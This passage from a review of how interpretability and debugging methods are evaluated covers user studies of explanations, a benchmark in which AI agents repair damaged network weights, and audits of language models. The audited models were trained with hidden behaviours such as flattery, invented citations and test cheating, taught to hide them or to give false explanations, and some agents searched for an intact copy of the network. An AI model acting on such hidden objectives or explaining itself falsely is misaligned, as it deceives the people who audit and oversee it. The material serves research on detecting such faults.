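The best explanation depends on the question. LIME fits a weighted sum near the input, so its scores are a good guide to the effect of raising a feature. SHAP scores are a poor guide to that effect but more useful than LIME's for detecting the data bug. The program also detected the bug more often when it had more explanations. It succeeded 63 per cent of the time with SHAP scores for one person in the dataset, 84 per cent with scores for ten people and nearly 100 per cent with scores for a hundred, so a developer looking at a single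 explanation would have had little chance of finding the bug.

People did much worse than the program even with the best explanations. The program's accuracy measures how much information about the question an explanation contains. Chen and colleagues use it only to screen explanations before a user study. Each group in their own two studies had 20 people, so small differences between the human results mean little.

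### Explanations that persuade

Recent user studies suggest that a bad explanation can do harm. In *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), people predicted the decisions of image classifiers, including one trained on biased pictures of huskies and wolves. Uninformative explanations made their predictions worse. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people judged whether a language model's answers were right. The more an explanation convinced them that an answer was right, the worse they were at spotting wrong answers. They rated explanations written after the fact, independently of the model's reasoning, as the most helpful for understanding how the model reached its answer.

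*"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) reports a similar danger in a crowdsourced experiment that varied the amount of persuasive "junk" in explanations. Asking users whether an explanation helped them is therefore a poor way to evaluate it.

These results mostly concern trust rather than understanding. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) points out that earlier studies of incorrect explanations measured how accurately people and AI worked together. That accuracy could fall because people misunderstood the model, or only because they trusted it too much or too little.

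### Agents that repair weights

AI agents can run many more experiments than a participant in a user study. *Bench the Weights* (Faro, Lopardo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can repair a damaged network by editing its weights directly. It used 42 public networks with 1 million to 230 million parameters. Thirty of them process language or classify images, and the rest do tasks such as speech recognition and depth estimation.

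An AI agent planted two or three bugs in each network, changing at most 3 per cent of the weights. The bugs reorder what the network has learned or change its signs but delete nothing, so an exact repair always exists. Each set of bugs had to pass three tests. The altered weights had to look like normal trained weights. Shortcuts such as refitting one layer had to recover less than half of the lost performance, and undoing any single bug had to recover less than a fifth. Finally, the agent had to repair the bugs itself using only the tools the solver would have.

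In one illustration, a small network that classifies handwritten digits has two bugs. The first makes six neurons respond to mirror images of their usual strokes, and the second sends those neurons' outputs to the wrong places in the next layer. Fixing only one of the bugs barely helps.

The solver had 25 minutes and 50 forward passes, each running the network on a batch of inputs. It could edit up to 3 per cent of the weights but could not compute gradients, which ruled out methods such as Integrated Gradients. Nobody told it that the network had been damaged, but it received the intact network's score, presented as the score of another network with the same architecture, so it knew what performance to aim for.

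Faro and colleagues measure success by the share of lost performance that the repair restores on hidden test data:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{repaired} - \text{modified}}{\text{original} - \text{modified}}$$

If the bugs lower a classifier's accuracy from 71 to 12 per cent and the repair raises it to 49 per cent, the recovery is

$$\frac{49 - 12}{71 - 12} = 63\%$$

A problem counts as solved if recovery is at least 75 per cent. The study gave 19 models two attempts at each problem, and the table shows seven of those models. The last two columns show how often a layer that the model named as suspicious had been modified, and how often a randomly chosen layer would have been.

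| Model | Average recovery | Problems solved | Named layers that were modified | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 80% | 73% | 85% | 60% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 49% | 35% | 77% | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 38% | 29% | 62% | 42% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 33% | 21% | 71% | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 28% | 29% | 76% | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 20% | 4% | 84% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 16% | 5% | 70% | 49% |

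GPT-6.2 Astra solved 30 or 31 of the 42 problems on each attempt, while most models recovered only 10 to 38 per cent of the lost performance. Progress has been rapid, since no model released before September 2026 solved more than one problem. Eleven of the problems have not been solved by any model.

Locating the bugs seemed easier than repairing them. Thirteen of the 19 models found them in at least two-thirds of their attempts. But an agent counted as finding them if it edited any altered block of weights, even if it later undid the edit, so an agent that tries many edits may succeed by luck. The comparison with chance is more informative. All the models that named layers did better than chance, but only by 4 to 26 percentage points.

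The most common failure was to make a correct edit and then undo it. In 85 per cent of these cases the edit had not improved the score, which the benchmark's design makes likely when other bugs remain. GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol kept about half of such edits, while most other models kept between a quarter and a third. On one text classifier with two bugs, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 found the first bug. Fable undid its fix because the score had not changed, while Astra kept the same fix because the repaired layers now looked like the healthy ones, and went on to solve the problem.

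Faro and colleagues asked the agents to begin each piece of code with a one-line hypothesis. The four most successful models, all from OpenAI, devoted at least 14 per cent of their hypotheses to two kinds of test: running the network on the same inputs before and after an edit, and switching off or bypassing a component to see whether the bug is there. But GPT-6 Luna ran these tests about as often and recovered only 10 per cent of the bugs, so good tests alone weren't enough.

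Agents often mistook a symptom for the cause. In 6 to 26 per cent of their hypotheses, depending on the model, they blamed a badly calibrated output and proposed refitting it, but only 1 to 11 per cent of these hypotheses were right. A wrong hypothesis did little harm if the agent gave it up in time. In one attempt, GPT-6.2 Astra spent 19 minutes on a layer that only looked broken, then found the real bugs and solved the problem. The evidence from hypotheses is uneven across models because GPT models wrote one for almost every piece of code, Claude Sonnet 5.5 for about one in eight, and Mistral Large 4 for almost none.

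On nine of the problems, extending the time limit from 25 minutes to two hours raised Gemini 4 Neon's recovery from 25 to 83 per cent, GPT-6.2 Sol's from 50 to 65 and Claude Opus 5.5's from 27 to 58. The longer runs were also allowed 1,000 forward passes instead of 50, and typically used more than 50, so the extra time may not explain the whole gain. Still, the typical 25-minute run had not used up its passes, so the main results partly measure how fast an agent works.

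Six of the 19 models also searched the computer for an undamaged copy of the network. There was none, and attempts that included a search usually went worse.

These agents had to work out a repair themselves, whereas *NNrepair* follows a fixed procedure. But they had two advantages that a developer may lack: a target score and the existence of an exact repair. The X-ray model that relied on pen marks had never been free of this fault, so no earlier version could have supplied a target score. Its weights correctly reflected its training data, so undoing a few changes to them would not have removed the fault.

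### Auditing language models

Planted faults in language models are usually unwanted behaviours that the model also tries to hide. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it, and three succeeded. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) point out in *AuditBench* that such exercises are hard to repeat, because people can't audit the same model again once they know the answer. They therefore built 56 models and had an AI agent investigate them instead of human teams.

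Each model has one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers trained each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with documents that describe it. They then used one of two methods to train the models not to confess. The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, could question each model and sometimes had one extra tool. It then made ten guesses, and one correct guess counted as success.

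The agent succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time with ordinary conversation alone. The best tools raised this to 58 per cent without looking inside the audited model. They used a second model to write many varied prompts, such as the beginnings of texts for the audited model to complete. Tools that read or change a model's internal activity raised average success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent for models trained on documents with the weaker method against confession, but lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points for models with the stronger method.

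Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall, but they helped in one case, where a group of models was sceptical of proposals to regulate AI. The agent discovered this scepticism in 1 of 16 runs by conversation alone, and in 8 when it used internal features related to regulation and criticism of government to guide its questions. With three other tools, two of which only generated prompts, it succeeded in 14 or 15 runs.

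Agents did not always draw the right conclusion from a tool's evidence. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder showed features about the format of programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. Agents also neglected useful tools, never using a simple text-completion tool in two-thirds of the runs that offered it.

An audit may also fail because the model doesn't reliably show the planted behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 smaller models from *AuditBench* before testing a new method on them. Each had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary model. Only seven passed, and the new method worked on all of them, but they were the clearest cases.

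Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, separated what a tool adds from what a model reveals about itself. They trained 720 copies of a small language model to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules that used between one and four of ten listed facts. Some copies also learned to explain their rule truthfully, some to give a false explanation, and some to give none. An agent saw ten decisions and then predicted others. This was its accuracy, in per cent, with different kinds of extra information:

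| Extra information | No explanation trained | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradient attribution | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Asking the model worked best when it explained itself truthfully. Otherwise, gradients and relevance patching, a related attribution method, were the only tools that reliably helped. Relevance patching was better at identifying which facts mattered than these figures suggest. On a measure that combines missed facts with false alarms, it raised the agent's score from 61.6 to 78.4 when the model had learned no explanation. The attributions did not provide the thresholds in the rule, so the agent still had to work those out.

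The gains in accuracy are modest compared with what a much simpler method achieves. A program that checked many possible decision trees against the ten decisions and took a vote among the consistent ones was right 77.1, 76.3 and 78.5 per cent of the time. It had the advantage of built-in information about the kind of rule involved, but it used nothing from inside the model.

Planted behaviours may also be easier to find than natural ones, because narrow training can leave unusually clear traces in a model's activity. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, therefore studied unexpected behaviours that nobody had planted. In 26 of 30 responses, the model Gemma said that a short function called randomNum returned numbers from 2 to 9, when it returned numbers from 2 to 11. When an agent renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake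 appeared in only 1 of 30 responses, so the names had caused the mistake.

Karvonen and colleagues collected thousands of such cases and asked another agent to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Three tools for reading a model's internal activity, which had all helped in earlier audits with planted behaviours, did not improve the agent's predictions. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour but almost never linked them. One tool's outputs identified the feature as a cause of the behaviour for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that changed it.

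The agent was not allowed to make the edit and see its effect, because that would have given away the answer. A developer can do so, and a full investigation of one behaviour costs about $1 to $2. The result therefore shows that these tools are a poor substitute for running the test, though they may still be useful for suggesting what to test.

### Different tasks, different standards

The percentages from these studies can't be compared directly, because the investigators had to do different things and received different help:

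| Study | Task | Help that a developer may not have |
|---|---|---|
| Adebayo and colleagues, 2022 | Detect an unreliable model | For one group, a warning about spurious signals |
| Cardozo and colleagues | Detect a planted signal | Explanations of 140 known models |
| Faro and colleagues | Locate and repair damaged weights | The intact network's score |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Describe a hidden behaviour | Knowledge that there is one, and ten guesses |
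| Zhong and colleagues | Predict decisions and identify the facts behind them | A short rule over ten listed facts |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Predict whether an edit changes a behaviour | The behaviour and a possible cause |

Success at one task is little evidence of success at the others. Heatmaps highlighted the sky behind the birds, but people who saw heatmaps of a similarly flawed model did not firmly reject it. Claude Sonnet 5.5 picked out damaged layers about as often as GPT-6.2 Astra but repaired very few networks. A repair also doesn't require a complete diagnosis, because Faro and colleagues score only how well the repaired network performs.

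The studies with planted faults also skip the step of deciding what counts as a fault. Karvonen and colleagues come closer to ordinary debugging by first having a language model read many responses and pick out behaviour that seems unexpected. Some of these cases are plainly errors, such as the randomNum case, which anyone can check by running the code. In another case, the model under study turned a light-hearted comedy into a story of psychological decline because the prompt contained the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". Changing "hooked on" to "love" kept the story a comedy. This test establishes what caused the change, but only the person who asked for the story can say whether the darker version was wrong.
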